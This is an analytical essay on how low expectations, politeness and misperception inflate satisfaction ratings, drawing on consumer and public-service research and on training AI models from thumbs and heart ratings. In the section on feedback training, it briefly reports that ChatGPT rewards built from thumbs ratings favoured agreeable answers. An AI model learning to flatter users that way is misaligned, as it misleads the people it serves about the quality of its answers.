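# Satisfaction ratings from people with low expectations, and their use as a training signal

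## What a rating contains besides the quality of the service

A satisfaction rating is a score that a person gives a service after using it, such as a number of stars, a thumbs up or down, or a tick beside "good" on a form. Hospitals, governments and companies use these ratings to compare providers and decide what to improve, and AI developers use them to train their systems. According to a long line of consumer research, people judge a service partly by comparing it with what they expected. If so, someone used to poor service may rate poor service highly, and anyone who relies on the rating will think the service was better than it was.

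Two hypothetical patients, Ruth and Grace, each saw a nurse about high blood pressure and rated the visit "very good". Ruth's nurse measured her blood pressure and asked about her symptoms before adjusting her medicine. Grace's nurse was courteous but changed the medicine without measuring or asking anything, and every clinic Grace has known works that way. Grace's visit comes from *Expectations of healthcare quality* (Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues, 2019), a survey that described it to 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries. Of these, 53% rated the care good, very good or excellent.

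### The parts of a score

A simple equation separates the things that can go into a rating:

s = αp + β(p − e) + c

- s is the inner score, the rating a person would give if the scale had no steps and no ends. A star or a thumb is a coarser version of it.
- p is perceived quality, how good she thinks the service was.
- e is the reference point, the level of service she compares it with, usually what she expected.
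- c is the reporting shift, the part that comes from how she answers: politeness, fear, a habit of using the top of the scale.
- α and β are weights, neither of them negative. α is the weight on quality as she perceives it, and β is the weight on disconfirmation, the difference p − e, which is positive when the service beats her expectation.

The equation does not include q, the quality of the service she received, judged by a standard that does not depend on her expectations, such as whether the nurse measured her blood pressure. People who collect ratings usually want to know q.

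If β were zero, expectations would not affect ratings, and only politeness and ignorance would be left to study. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of computer-written health messages, provides some evidence that β is not zero. Participants changed their preferences among the messages once they learned how a program had generated each one, regardless of their earlier helpfulness ratings. The paper's explanation is that a label promising sophisticated personalisation raises e, while the same message under a more modest label can exceed a lower e. A label might also affect ratings through c, if people feel they ought to prefer the more advanced system.

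The effect may be small. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, the share of prompts whose answers exceeded expectations had a correlation of only 0.169 with satisfaction over the whole session. For the share whose answers fell short, the correlation was −0.143. These figures are not estimates of β. An answer that exceeds expectations is often a better answer too, so αp may account for some of the correlation, while noise in people's reports of their expectations pulls the correlation toward zero.

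The equation also treats p and e as independent, but they may not be. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) oversold a language model to some users and undersold it to others. Before anyone had used the model, the oversold group rated it higher on a questionnaire about perceived intelligence, 5.46 against 4.79, and using it for three tasks narrowed the gap without closing it. With p held fixed, a higher e should lower the score, but here it went with a higher score, which makes sense if people partly see what they were told to expect. A low expectation can therefore raise a rating, because e is subtracted from p, and also lower it, by reducing p.

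### Three causes of a high rating for poor service

Grace's "very good" has three possible explanations. She may be unable to tell that the visit was poor (p is higher than q). She may see accurately what happened but have expected so little that the visit still beat her expectations (e is low). Or she may think the visit was mediocre but answer kindly because the nurse can hear her or because complaining feels rude (c is high).

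The examples below apply the equation to each explanation, with α and β both set to 1 and quality on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Case | q | p | e | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, good service | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Grace misjudges the visit | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Grace expected little | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Grace answers kindly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The score is 7 in every row. A single rating gives one equation with three unknowns, p, e and c, even if the weights are known. Combinations of these explanations also fit. If Grace expected a 2 and added one point out of courtesy, she would also give a 7. But the explanations call for different remedies. Grace could learn what a blood pressure visit should include, go to a better clinic, or fill in the form anonymously at home, and each of these would change a different term.

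Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference or standard that a person has lowered to fit what deprivation or constraint left available, as when someone expects little because good service was never on offer. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives such adaptation as one reason why preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want or deserve.

### Leniency as a single constant

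Suppose Grace perceives quality correctly, so that p = q. The equation then becomes

s = (α + β)q + (c − βe)

The term in q rises with the quality of the service. The remainder, c − βe, is constant for each person and is called leniency here. A rater is lenient if her constant is higher than other people's and severe if it is lower. Low expectations and answering kindly both raise leniency.

Collecting more ratings from Grace would not show whether she expected little or answers kindly. Her constant is 0 − 1 = −1 in the row where she expected little and 3 − 4 = −1 in the row where she answers kindly, so her score for any visit is 2q − 1 under both explanations. Ruth's score is 2q − 7, six points lower than Grace's for the same visit, and the ratings alone cannot show why. To find out, someone has to change one quantity while keeping the other fixed, for example by raising people's expectations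 before the visit or by changing who asks for the rating.

Misjudgement can also be part of the constant. If Grace overestimates every visit by 1.5 points, her score is 2(q + 1.5) − 4, which is again 2q − 1. But patients often misjudge a service by missing differences in its quality. A patient who does not know that a nurse should measure her blood pressure will give the same score before and after the clinic starts doing it. Her ratings then rise less with quality, and subtracting a constant cannot correct this because it changes every rating by the same amount.

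Leniency is also constant only while e stays the same. If Grace moved to a town with a good clinic, her expectations would probably rise within a few visits, and she would rate the old clinic more harshly even if her manners stayed the same.

### How feedback trains an AI system

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates text in reply to a user's prompt. No one can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers train these models partly on how people react to their replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

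The feedback comes in several formats. A user may press a thumb up or down, rate an answer from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. For choices, the usual reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model assigns. Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over a large set of recorded choices. This quantity is large when the model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, because only the difference between scores matters. Leniency that applies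 equally to both answers therefore cancels out when a person chooses between them, but it remains in a thumbs or star rating.

Thumbs and similar signals can be used without a second answer for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and labelled each answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not. They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart in a given conversation. In the last stage, a larger language model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the best-scoring answer served as the example for the next update. The researchers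 also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They also found that users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, which looks more like c than a judgement of the answer. Other companies have used similar signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further source of reward, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

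Each example in the training data contains a conversation, an answer and a label, but no entry for q, e or c. If Ruth and Grace were rating a chatbot's medical advice and both pressed the thumb up, the reward model would receive a 1 in each case and be trained to predict it.

### Three questions for the evidence

The 53% in the survey by Roder-DeWan and colleagues suggests that it is normal for people to rate poor service highly. Their other descriptions of bad care, which included visits with poor communication or disrespectful treatment, drew similar shares of 54% to 57%. But the survey had no description of good care for comparison, so its results cannot be used to separate people who tolerate poor care from people who tick "good" for everything. Someone choosing at random among the five options would pick "good" or better 60% of the time. Random choice cannot explain all the favourable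 ratings, because respondents with no formal education had 2.2 times the odds of giving one compared with university graduates. It could still account for a good part of the total.

A later survey found that far fewer people rated poor care favourably. Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, described one poor visit and one adequate visit to 18,312 people who had used health care in the past year. Only 16.1% rated the poor visit fair or better, ranging from 6.3% in the UK to 41.1% in South Korea. With the older survey's stricter cut-off of "good" or better, the share drops to about 8%. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference between the surveys to the wording of their descriptions, nationally representative samples, and the inclusion of people with less education and income. But including these people should have raised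 the share, because in their data less educated and poorer respondents were more likely to rate the poor visit favourably. The wording probably explains much of the difference, so no single percentage will apply across different kinds of service.

Roder-DeWan and colleagues argue that low expectations, rather than ignorance, explain the high ratings of poor care, because anyone can recognise disrespect, yet respondents rated disrespectful care as generously as incompetent care. This is evidence against misjudgement, but it doesn't rule out a reporting shift. People who reported excellent mental health had nearly four times the odds of rating the poor visit well, which could reflect a tendency to answer any question positively. A history of discrimination by health staff raised the odds by 47%, consistent with bad experiences lowering expectations, though Lewis and colleagues found no clear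 link of that kind in their sample.

Because respondents rated two descriptions, Lewis and colleagues could class 5.7% of them as "easy to please", meaning they were generous to both visits, as people with a high personal constant would be. Another 10.5% were generous to the poor visit and hard on the adequate one. A constant cannot reverse the order of two visits, so these people seem to have misjudged them, perhaps because they were impressed that the poor visit ended with a prescription. However, the cut-offs also place a respondent in this group if she marked the poor visit "fair" and the adequate one "good", even though she ranked them correctly. In both surveys, people were rating a stranger's visit and had no nurse of their own to thank or fear, so courtesy may affect ordinary feedback more than it affected these ratings.

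How lenient ratings affect a system or organisation that adjusts itself to raise its scores depends largely on where the lenient raters are. If they are spread evenly over every kind of request, their leniency raises all scores by a similar amount and changes few decisions. If they are concentrated among, say, speakers of a language in which every chatbot so far has been bad, their low expectations can lead a reward model trained on their ratings to score poor answers in that language highly, and a developer who fixes the lowest-scoring problems first will reach theirs last.

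## Theories of satisfaction as a comparison with expectation

The term β(p − e) in the score comes from a model in the marketing researcher Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether high expectations raise or lower satisfaction with a product. Oliver's model allowed for both effects, and it became the usual starting point for later studies of satisfaction.

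### Oliver's model

The model follows a customer from before a purchase to the decision whether to buy again. As Shukla, Mishra and Dwivedi (2023) describe it in *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a review of the model and its extensions, she goes through these steps:

1. She forms an expectation of the product from advertising, other people's accounts and her own experience.
2. She uses the product and forms a view of how well it performed. This is perceived performance, or p.
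3. She compares the two, and any difference is disconfirmation. If they match, the product has confirmed her expectation.
4. Her satisfaction depends on the expectation she started with and on the disconfirmation.
5. Her satisfaction then affects her attitude to the product and her intention to buy it again.

Repeat visits are weak evidence of satisfaction. Shukla and colleagues point out that dissatisfied customers also come back when they have no alternative or when switching would cost too much, so patients may keep returning to a clinic only because it is the only one in town.

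Oliver tested the model in a field study of flu inoculation, with one stage before the inoculation and one after. The results supported the model both for people who had the injection and for people who did not. The second group had only their own decision to judge, since they received no service, so the model seems to cover choices as well as purchases. But an injection is an awkward first test, because someone who stays well all winter cannot tell whether it protected her. When performance is this hard to see, people may have little except their expectation to judge by.

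### Contrast and assimilation

Expectations can move a judgement towards or away from what a person expected. Movement away is called contrast. For example, a visit that Ruth would find careless pleases Grace because it is better than she is used to. Oliver explained contrast with adaptation-level theory, in which people judge anything new by its distance from a level set by their past experience. He thought surprise would make the distance feel larger.

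Assimilation pulls the judgement towards the expectation. Patients who expect an excellent clinic rate an ordinary visit generously, and those who expect a bad one rate it harshly. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who chose a product dislike finding that they chose badly, so they rate it closer to what they had hoped for. As Schiebler (2019) notes in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, this explains assimilation only when a product falls short. Grace's visit beat her low expectation, so she has no disappointment to explain away, and dissonance would not lead her to mark the visit down.

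The other explanation is that people treat an expectation, whether high or low, as a hypothesis and look for evidence that confirms it. Grace might miss the good parts of a visit because she was not looking for them.

Adding a term for assimilation to the score gives

s = αp + β(p − e) + γe + c = (α + β)p − (β − γ)e + c

where γ, which is not negative, is the weight with which the expectation pulls the judgement towards itself. If p stays the same and e drops by one point, the score changes by β − γ. A low expectation therefore raises the rating only when β exceeds γ. If γ is larger, people with low expectations are the severe raters.

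Suppose Ruth visits Grace's clinic and both women perceive the visit as a 4. Ruth expected a 7 and Grace a 1. With α and β both set to 0.5 and no reporting shift, their scores depend on γ as follows.

| γ | Grace's score (e = 1) | Ruth's score (e = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

In the middle row, expectation has no effect. Schiebler shows that a literal reading of Oliver's model gives this result. If disconfirmation is p − e and satisfaction is disconfirmation plus expectation, then satisfaction is (p − e) + e, which is just p. Expectations matter only if the weights on disconfirmation and expectation differ, or if people do something other than subtraction.

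The condition β > γ also takes p as given, although overselling a language model to its users seemed to raise p as well as e. Suppose perception lies part of the way from the true quality to the expectation, so that p = (1 − δ)q + δe, with δ between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the score shows that a low expectation raises the rating of a service of given quality only when

β > γ + (α + β)δ

With α and β at 0.5 and γ at zero, δ has to be below 0.5 for Grace to rate the visit higher than Ruth does. If perception moves more than halfway to the expectation, Grace rates it lower, even though nothing pulls her judgement directly towards her expectation.

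In the studies that Schiebler pooled, assimilation looks stronger than contrast. People who expected more were generally more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.29 between expectations and satisfaction across 82 samples and 19,102 people. Part of this correlation is probably due to choice, since people who expect a good product have often picked one. The correlation was lower but still positive (0.18) in experiments, where researchers control more of what people expect or receive. It was higher for services (0.33) than for products (0.23), which fits the idea that people rely on their expectations when quality is hard to judge. These results are evidence against a general rule that low expectations produce high ratings.

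An average correlation can hide effects that run in opposite directions, so contrast may still occur in particular cases. Rolph Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, compared four theories: assimilation, contrast, a theory in which any mismatch is unpleasant and lowers the rating, and a combination in which people assimilate small gaps and exaggerate large ones. He found that a very large gap between high expectations and actual performance could produce a worse evaluation than a somewhat smaller gap. This fits the combined theory, in which γ outweighs β for small gaps and β outweighs γ for large ones. If the same holds when expectations are lower than the actual service, a patient who expected slightly poor care would rate it a little too severely, and one who expected terrible care would rate it too leniently.

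### Predicted, deserved, ideal and tolerable service

So far e has stood for what a person predicts she will get, but she could also compare a service with other standards. Schiebler lists four, taken from Miller (1977): what performance will be, what it should be given what the customer deserves, what it can be at its best, and the least it must be. The table shows Grace's level for each standard and the gap between that level and a visit of quality 4.

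| Standard | Grace's level | Gap after a visit of quality 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 4 | 0 |
| Deserved | 7 | −3 |
| Ideal | 9 | −5 |
| Minimum tolerable | 3 | +1 |

The same visit matches what she predicted, falls short of what she thinks she deserves and meets the minimum she would accept. If she is asked whether it was "better or worse than expected", she could make any of these three comparisons.

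The choice of standard matters for an old objection to Oliver's model. Suppose Grace expects a dreadful visit and gets one. In the model, having her expectation confirmed leads to satisfaction. Shukla and colleagues accept that an inferior product, such as a throwaway one, can meet expectations and leave customers acceptably satisfied. That is plausible for a disposable razor, but much less so for a clinic. Tse and Wilton credit an early form of the objection to LaTour and Peat, whose example was a consumer forced to buy an inferior brand. She gets what she expected, but it would be odd to call her satisfied.

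One reply is that people also respond to performance itself. In *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (1988), Tse and Wilton report a laboratory experiment in which perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. In the equation this means that α is above zero. Oliver's model contains another reply, because the expectation has its own place in step 4: a person who starts from a low expectation starts from a low level of satisfaction. When the service exactly matches the expectation, p = e and the score becomes

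s = (α + γ)p + c

A dreadful visit then gets a low score unless α and γ are both zero.

Santos and Boote (2003), in *A theoretical exploration and model of consumer expectations, post-purchase affective states*, use more than one standard of expectation. The core standard is the predicted level, and the others range from the ideal down to the minimum tolerable. They also replace the single scale of satisfaction with four states: delight, satisfaction, acceptance and dissatisfaction. They describe acceptance as "negative indifference", which seems to fit how Grace might feel about a visit that was as poor as she predicted but still tolerable. She could not record that state on a form that offers only a thumb up or a thumb down.

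These replies have different consequences for interpreting ratings. If α is large, ratings carry information about quality even when they come from people who expected very little. If people compare a service with what they think they deserve, their ratings depend on that belief, which deprivation may also have lowered. The correlations Schiebler pooled don't clearly show which standard people use. Satisfaction correlated at 0.60 with disconfirmation of predictions and at 0.63 with disconfirmation of what people wanted or thought they should get.

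### Estimates from Swedish customers

Anderson and Sullivan (1993), in *The Antecedents and Consequences of Customer Satisfaction for Firms*, estimated a version of the model outside the laboratory, using a nationally representative survey of 22,300 customers of major products and services in Sweden. Satisfaction depended on perceived quality and disconfirmation. Anderson and Sullivan were surprised to find that expectations had no direct effect. Quality that fell short of expectations affected satisfaction more than quality that exceeded them.

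"No direct effect" means that expectations did not help to predict satisfaction once the analysis had accounted for perceived quality and disconfirmation, so γ in the equation is zero. Expectations could still affect satisfaction through the gap. If the gap is p − e, a γ of zero is the most favourable case for the claim that low expectations raise ratings, because nothing then offsets β.

Anderson and Sullivan also proposed an account, resembling a statistical test, of when people notice a gap between expectation and experience. A customer begins with a range of quality that she thinks likely, and she registers disconfirmation only if her experience differs enough for her to reject the idea that quality was what she expected. Otherwise, she takes the quality to be what she expected, and her satisfaction follows her expectation. Consistent with this, they found disconfirmation more likely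 when quality was easy to evaluate. So a patient with low expectations could rate waiting times generously, because she can measure them, but rate a diagnosis harshly, because she cannot check it.

Eugene Anderson (1994), in *Cross-Category Variation in Customer Satisfaction and Retention*, analyzed the Swedish survey again with more years of data and estimated the weights separately for each firm in each year. Quality and satisfaction were both on ten-point scales. On average, one extra point of perceived quality went with 0.45 points more satisfaction. A point of shortfall lowered satisfaction by 0.22, while a point of surplus raised it by only 0.08. This time expectations had a positive direct effect, though a smaller one than quality, so the two analyses differ on whether γ is zero or slightly positive.

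Because the weights are unequal, a lenient rater's higher score comes more from avoiding disappointment than from being pleasantly surprised. Suppose three customers all perceive a service as a 4, and the shortfall or surplus each one reports is simply that perception minus their expectation. The customer who expected a 7 loses 3 × 0.22 = 0.66 points, the one who expected a 4 loses nothing, and the one who expected a 1 gains 3 × 0.08 = 0.24. Avoiding disappointment accounts for 0.66 of the 0.90 points between the first customer and the last. The positive direct effect of expectations would offset some of this difference.

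However, the reports of disconfirmation are hard to treat as simple differences between quality and expectations. Interviewers asked about all three in the same telephone call, after the purchase, so customers had to remember what they had expected. If customers were subtracting their expectations from the quality they perceived, those with higher expectations should have reported fewer pleasant surprises. Instead they reported more, with a correlation of 0.33 between expectations and positive disconfirmation.

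Schiebler found the same pattern across studies, with an average correlation of 0.12 between expectations and disconfirmation. In the same studies, expectations and perceived performance had a correlation of 0.34. If these two vary equally and people judge disconfirmation by subtracting expectations from perceived performance, the correlation between expectations and disconfirmation should be about −0.57. Schiebler suspects that reported disconfirmation may overlap with satisfaction itself, so that people who liked a service say it was "better than expected" to mean that they liked it. In 11 of 113 samples, disconfirmation and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.80 or more, as one would expect from two questions about the same thing. A large estimated weight on reported disconfirmation is therefore weak evidence for a large β.

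### Gains and losses in economic theory

Anderson connects the greater weight of shortfalls with prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In prospect theory people value an outcome by its difference x from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A later version of the theory uses the formula

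v(x) = x^a if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −k(−x)^a if x < 0

When the exponent a is below 1, each further point of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The number k measures loss aversion, and a value above 1 means that losses weigh more than gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a at 0.88 and k at 2.25 from choices between gambles for money. The ratio of the two Swedish weights, 0.22 to 0.08, is 2.75, which is in the same range as their estimate of k, though a satisfaction scale and a gamble measure different things.

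If v were all that people cared about, only the gap would matter, and the objection about confirmed bad expectations would apply in full. In 2006 the economists Kőszegi and Rabin proposed a model in which people care about the outcome itself as well as the gap, and in which the reference point is what they recently expected. When quality is the only thing at stake and people perceive it correctly, a simple form of their model is

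U = q + η(q − e) if q ≥ e, and U = q + ηk(q − e) if q < e

where U is utility and η is the weight on gains and losses. This is the score equation with α = 1, no assimilation and no reporting shift, except that β now has two values: η above the expectation and ηk below it. U describes how well things go for the person, whereas s describes what she reports, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether the gain-loss part belongs in a measure of welfare.

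Kőszegi and Rabin also allow for uncertain expectations. The person then compares what she got with each outcome she thought possible, weighted by its probability. Suppose a patient thought a visit was equally likely to be a 2 or a 6, and it turns out to be a 4. She has gained two points relative to the 2 and lost two relative to the 6, so the gain-loss part of her utility is η(1 − k). With η = 1 and k = 2.25, this is −1.25, and her utility is 2.75. A patient who was sure of a 4 has a utility of 4. Both patients expected a 4 on average and received one, but the uncertain patient is worse off because her loss relative to the 6 counts for more than her gain relative to the 2.

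### How expectations catch up with quality

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model people expect what will in fact happen, at least on average. A simple rule shows how experience could bring this about. After each visit, the patient moves her expectation part of the way towards the quality she has just received:

e(t+1) = e(t) + λ(q − e(t))

Here t counts visits and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. Subtracting both sides from q gives

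q − e(t+1) = (1 − λ)(q − e(t))

so every visit multiplies the gap by 1 − λ. After n visits at constant quality the gap is (1 − λ)^n times its original size, and it shrinks towards zero whether the service is good or bad.

The table shows two patients who both start with an expectation of 6. One attends a clinic of quality 3 and the other a clinic of quality 8. Adaptation closes half the gap between expectation and quality after each visit, and the full score uses α = β = 1 and γ = c = 0.

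| Visit | Gap at quality 3 | Gap at quality 8 | Full score at quality 3 | Full score at quality 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.5 |
| 6 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 2.91 | 8.06 |

By the sixth visit, a rating of the gap alone is nearly the same at both clinics. The full scores still differ by about 5 points, down from 10 at the first visit. In general, a one-point difference in quality changes the score by α + β points when patients have the same expectation, and by α + γ points once each has adapted to her own clinic. How much adaptation harms a rating therefore depends on how much the rating reflects the gap.

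A gap rating is also higher when quality is improving. If quality rises by d points per visit, expectation lags behind and the gap settles at d/λ. With λ at 0.5, a bad clinic that improves by 0.2 points per visit settles at a gap of 0.4, while an excellent clinic that stays the same has a gap of zero.

Anderson's comparison of Swedish industries offers some indirect support for adaptation. In industries with few competitors, quality and expectations were both lower, and customers reported fewer surprises, good or bad. They seem to have learned what to expect, although Anderson adds that these industries may also innovate less and so surprise customers less often. Even with lower expectations, these customers were less satisfied than those in more competitive industries, as one would expect if α + γ is above zero.

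Expectations may also stop adapting before they match the quality a customer receives. In Anderson and Sullivan's account, a customer who doesn't notice a small gap between the two thinks the quality is what she expected, so she has no reason to revise her expectation. Standards other than predictions may hardly change. Schiebler notes that researchers assume beliefs about what a service should be are more stable than predictions, because they rest on needs and desires. After ten poor visits, Grace may predict the eleventh perfectly and still think she deserves better. Her rating will then depend on whether she has in mind what she predicted or what she thinks she deserves when she fills in the form.

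## Experiments that raise or lower expectations

People's choice of provider may explain part of the correlation between expectations and satisfaction in surveys. Researchers can avoid this problem by leading randomly chosen people to expect a lot and the rest to expect little, then giving everyone the same product or service.

In the score equation, such an experiment keeps q constant and changes e. Raising e by one point then changes the rating by

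γ + (α + β)δ − β

The experiment measures only this sum, so a result of zero could mean either that expectations have no effect or that contrast, the last term, cancels out the other two.

### Pens, plants and video disc players

Richard Cardozo published the first widely recognised experiment on expectations and consumer satisfaction in 1965. As Schiebler describes it, participants evaluated a pen after forming high or low expectations, and some put more effort into getting it than others. Participants who had made little effort rated the pen lower if their expectations were high than if they were low, which is a contrast effect. The direction reversed among those who had made a lot of effort, as Cardozo had predicted from cognitive dissonance.

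Later experiments had conflicting results. Olshavsky and Miller (1972) found assimilation. Rolph Anderson found both assimilation and contrast, depending on the size of the gap between expectations and actual performance. Cohen and Goldberg (1970) and Olson and Dover (1976) found no significant effect. In the experiments by Anderson and by Olshavsky and Miller, expectations also changed people's ratings of the product's performance, so part of the effect came through perceived performance (p).

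Churchill and Surprenant (1982) tested two products, a plant and a video disc player. For the plant, expectations, performance and disconfirmation were related to satisfaction as Oliver's model predicts. For the video disc player, performance alone determined satisfaction. Participants noticed whether the player had beaten their expectations, but this did not affect their satisfaction. The difference between the products may depend on how easy each is to judge. Schiebler cites experiments by Yi (1993) and Nyer (1996) in which assimilation was stronger when the experience of a product was ambiguous.

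Schiebler also ran his own experiment, in which participants received other people's opinions of a product before they experienced it. Only the product's quality affected their satisfaction. But across the 26 experimental samples he pooled, with 2,669 participants, the correlation between expectations and satisfaction was 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.24). This isn't a pure estimate of the effect of changing expectations, because Schiebler counted a study as an experiment if it manipulated either expectations or performance. In the studies that manipulated only performance, participants brought their own expectations, and a generally positive person may both expect more and give higher ratings.

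Cardozo's contrast effect has turned out to be rare. Of the 82 samples of all kinds in which Schiebler could compare expectations with satisfaction, only one had a significantly negative correlation.

### A press release about clean streets

Researchers in public administration studied this question because governments use satisfaction surveys to judge their services. In a study of English local government, James (2011) told people that a service was performing excellently or poorly. He was interested in normative expectations, the level of service people think there should be. *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu, 2017) reports that he found a slight contrast effect, in which people with very high expectations tended to be less satisfied.

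Gregg Van Ryzin (2013) designed an experiment to test the whole model. Participants read a press release from an imaginary city called Hometown, which had budget difficulties. In one version, the city warned that streets might be less clean and potholes might take longer to fix, and in the other it promised to maintain its usual standards. Participants then saw a photograph of a typical street, either almost clean or slightly littered, and rated their satisfaction with the city government. Van Ryzin randomly chose which press release and which photograph each person saw.

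The press releases changed people's expectations, and the photographs changed their ratings of the street. On a scale from 1 to 7, average expectations were 3.75 after the gloomy press release and 4.61 after the reassuring one, while ratings of the street were 2.77 for the littered photograph and 4.06 for the cleaner one. People who saw the cleaner street were more satisfied, but the press release had no detectable effect on satisfaction.

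Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu repeated the experiment three times with participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay:

1. The first study, with 309 people, used the original press releases and similar photographs.
2. The second, with 173 people, used stronger wording and a street that was either spotless or covered in litter, in case Van Ryzin's differences had been too subtle.
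3. The third, with 165 people, reversed the order. Participants saw the photograph first and then read the press release, which the city had supposedly issued two months earlier.

Low expectations were associated with lower satisfaction ratings in all three studies. In the first two, the photograph had a large effect on satisfaction, and the reassuring press release raised it a little. Among people who saw the clean street in the first study, average satisfaction was 4.57 after the gloomy release and 4.92 after the reassuring one. In the third study, the corresponding averages were 3.83 and 5.71.

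The second study was a weaker test of extreme expectations than it seems. Its press releases were more strongly worded, but its test statistics imply that they moved average expectations about 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.7 in the first study. The new photographs did make a much bigger difference to satisfaction.

Filtenborg, Gaardboe and Sigsgaard-Rasmussen (2017), in *Experimental replication*, repeated Van Ryzin's experiment with 1,425 Danish citizens, asking about schools and libraries. They reproduced his findings but, like Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu, also found that expectations affected satisfaction directly. Chen, Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment in Hong Kong in 2017 and Shenzhen in 2021, and their results, reported in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction"*, also supported his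 findings.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the model. In *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, the first meta-analysis of the model for public services, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe satisfaction as occurring when perceived performance meets or exceeds expectations. By that description, people who expected dirty streets and saw a clean one should be the most satisfied. But in the first two replications, they were no more satisfied than people who had expected a clean street.

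### Contrast without an interaction

Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu conclude that their first study ruled out disconfirmation. Their main test was whether the effect of the press release depended on the photograph, as they reasoned it should if people compare performance with expectations. They found no such interaction in the first two studies.

But subtracting an expectation from performance does not produce an interaction. Suppose people perceive the clean street as a 6 and the littered one as a 3. They expect a 2 after the gloomy release and a 5 after the reassuring one. The table shows their scores with α and β set to 0.5 and no assimilation or reporting shift. In the last column, shortfalls count twice as much as surpluses.

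| Street | Press release | p − e | Score with equal weights | Score with shortfalls doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gloomy | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean | Reassuring | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Littered | Gloomy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Littered | Reassuring | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, the reassuring release lowers the score by 1.5 points for both streets, so there is no interaction even though everyone is comparing the street with an expectation. An interaction appears only when shortfalls weigh more, because the release then lowers the score by 1.5 points for the clean street and 2.5 for the littered one. The missing interaction is therefore some evidence against the extra weight that the Swedish estimates and prospect theory give to shortfalls, although such an interaction is hard to detect with a few hundred people.

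The direction of the effect is better evidence against contrast. The gloomy release led to higher scores in both score columns, but to lower scores in the replications. Contrast may still have had an effect, but something stronger outweighed it.

The press releases probably did not change how clean the street looked to people. In the first and third studies, people who saw the same photograph gave similar ratings of cleanliness whichever press release they had read. The press release in the third study moved satisfaction by almost two points without a significant change in perceived cleanliness, so it seems to have affected satisfaction without changing p. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu suggest that people used the press release as an anchor, a starting point that biases later judgements towards itself. They also consider whether the order of the questions primed people to answer more positively,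 but doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the reassuring release raised satisfaction most when the street was clean.

Another explanation is possible. The gloomy release announced that many city services would get worse, and the final question was about satisfaction with the city government's performance. A person could think the street was fine and still give the government a lower rating because of cuts to other services.

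### What random assignment can and cannot establish

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what the researchers gave them. If satisfaction differs by more than chance would allow, the press release caused the difference. But it may not have done so by changing expectations, since people also learn something about the government from a press release it wrote. Overselling a language model to its users raises the same problem, because they may treat the sales pitch as information about the product.

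Researchers also cannot assign disconfirmation. They can choose the press release and the photograph, but each person judges whether the street was better than expected. Schiebler suspects that "better than expected" often just means that people liked what they saw. If so, reported disconfirmation will predict satisfaction even when nobody compared the street with an expectation.

This may be why Van Ryzin's data supported the model under only one of two analyses. An ordinary regression on people's answers confirmed the links between expectations, disconfirmation and satisfaction, but the comparison of randomly assigned groups showed only the effect of performance. It may also help explain why Chen and colleagues reproduced his findings and concluded that the model "holds promise", while Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu thought a crucial part of it needed rethinking.

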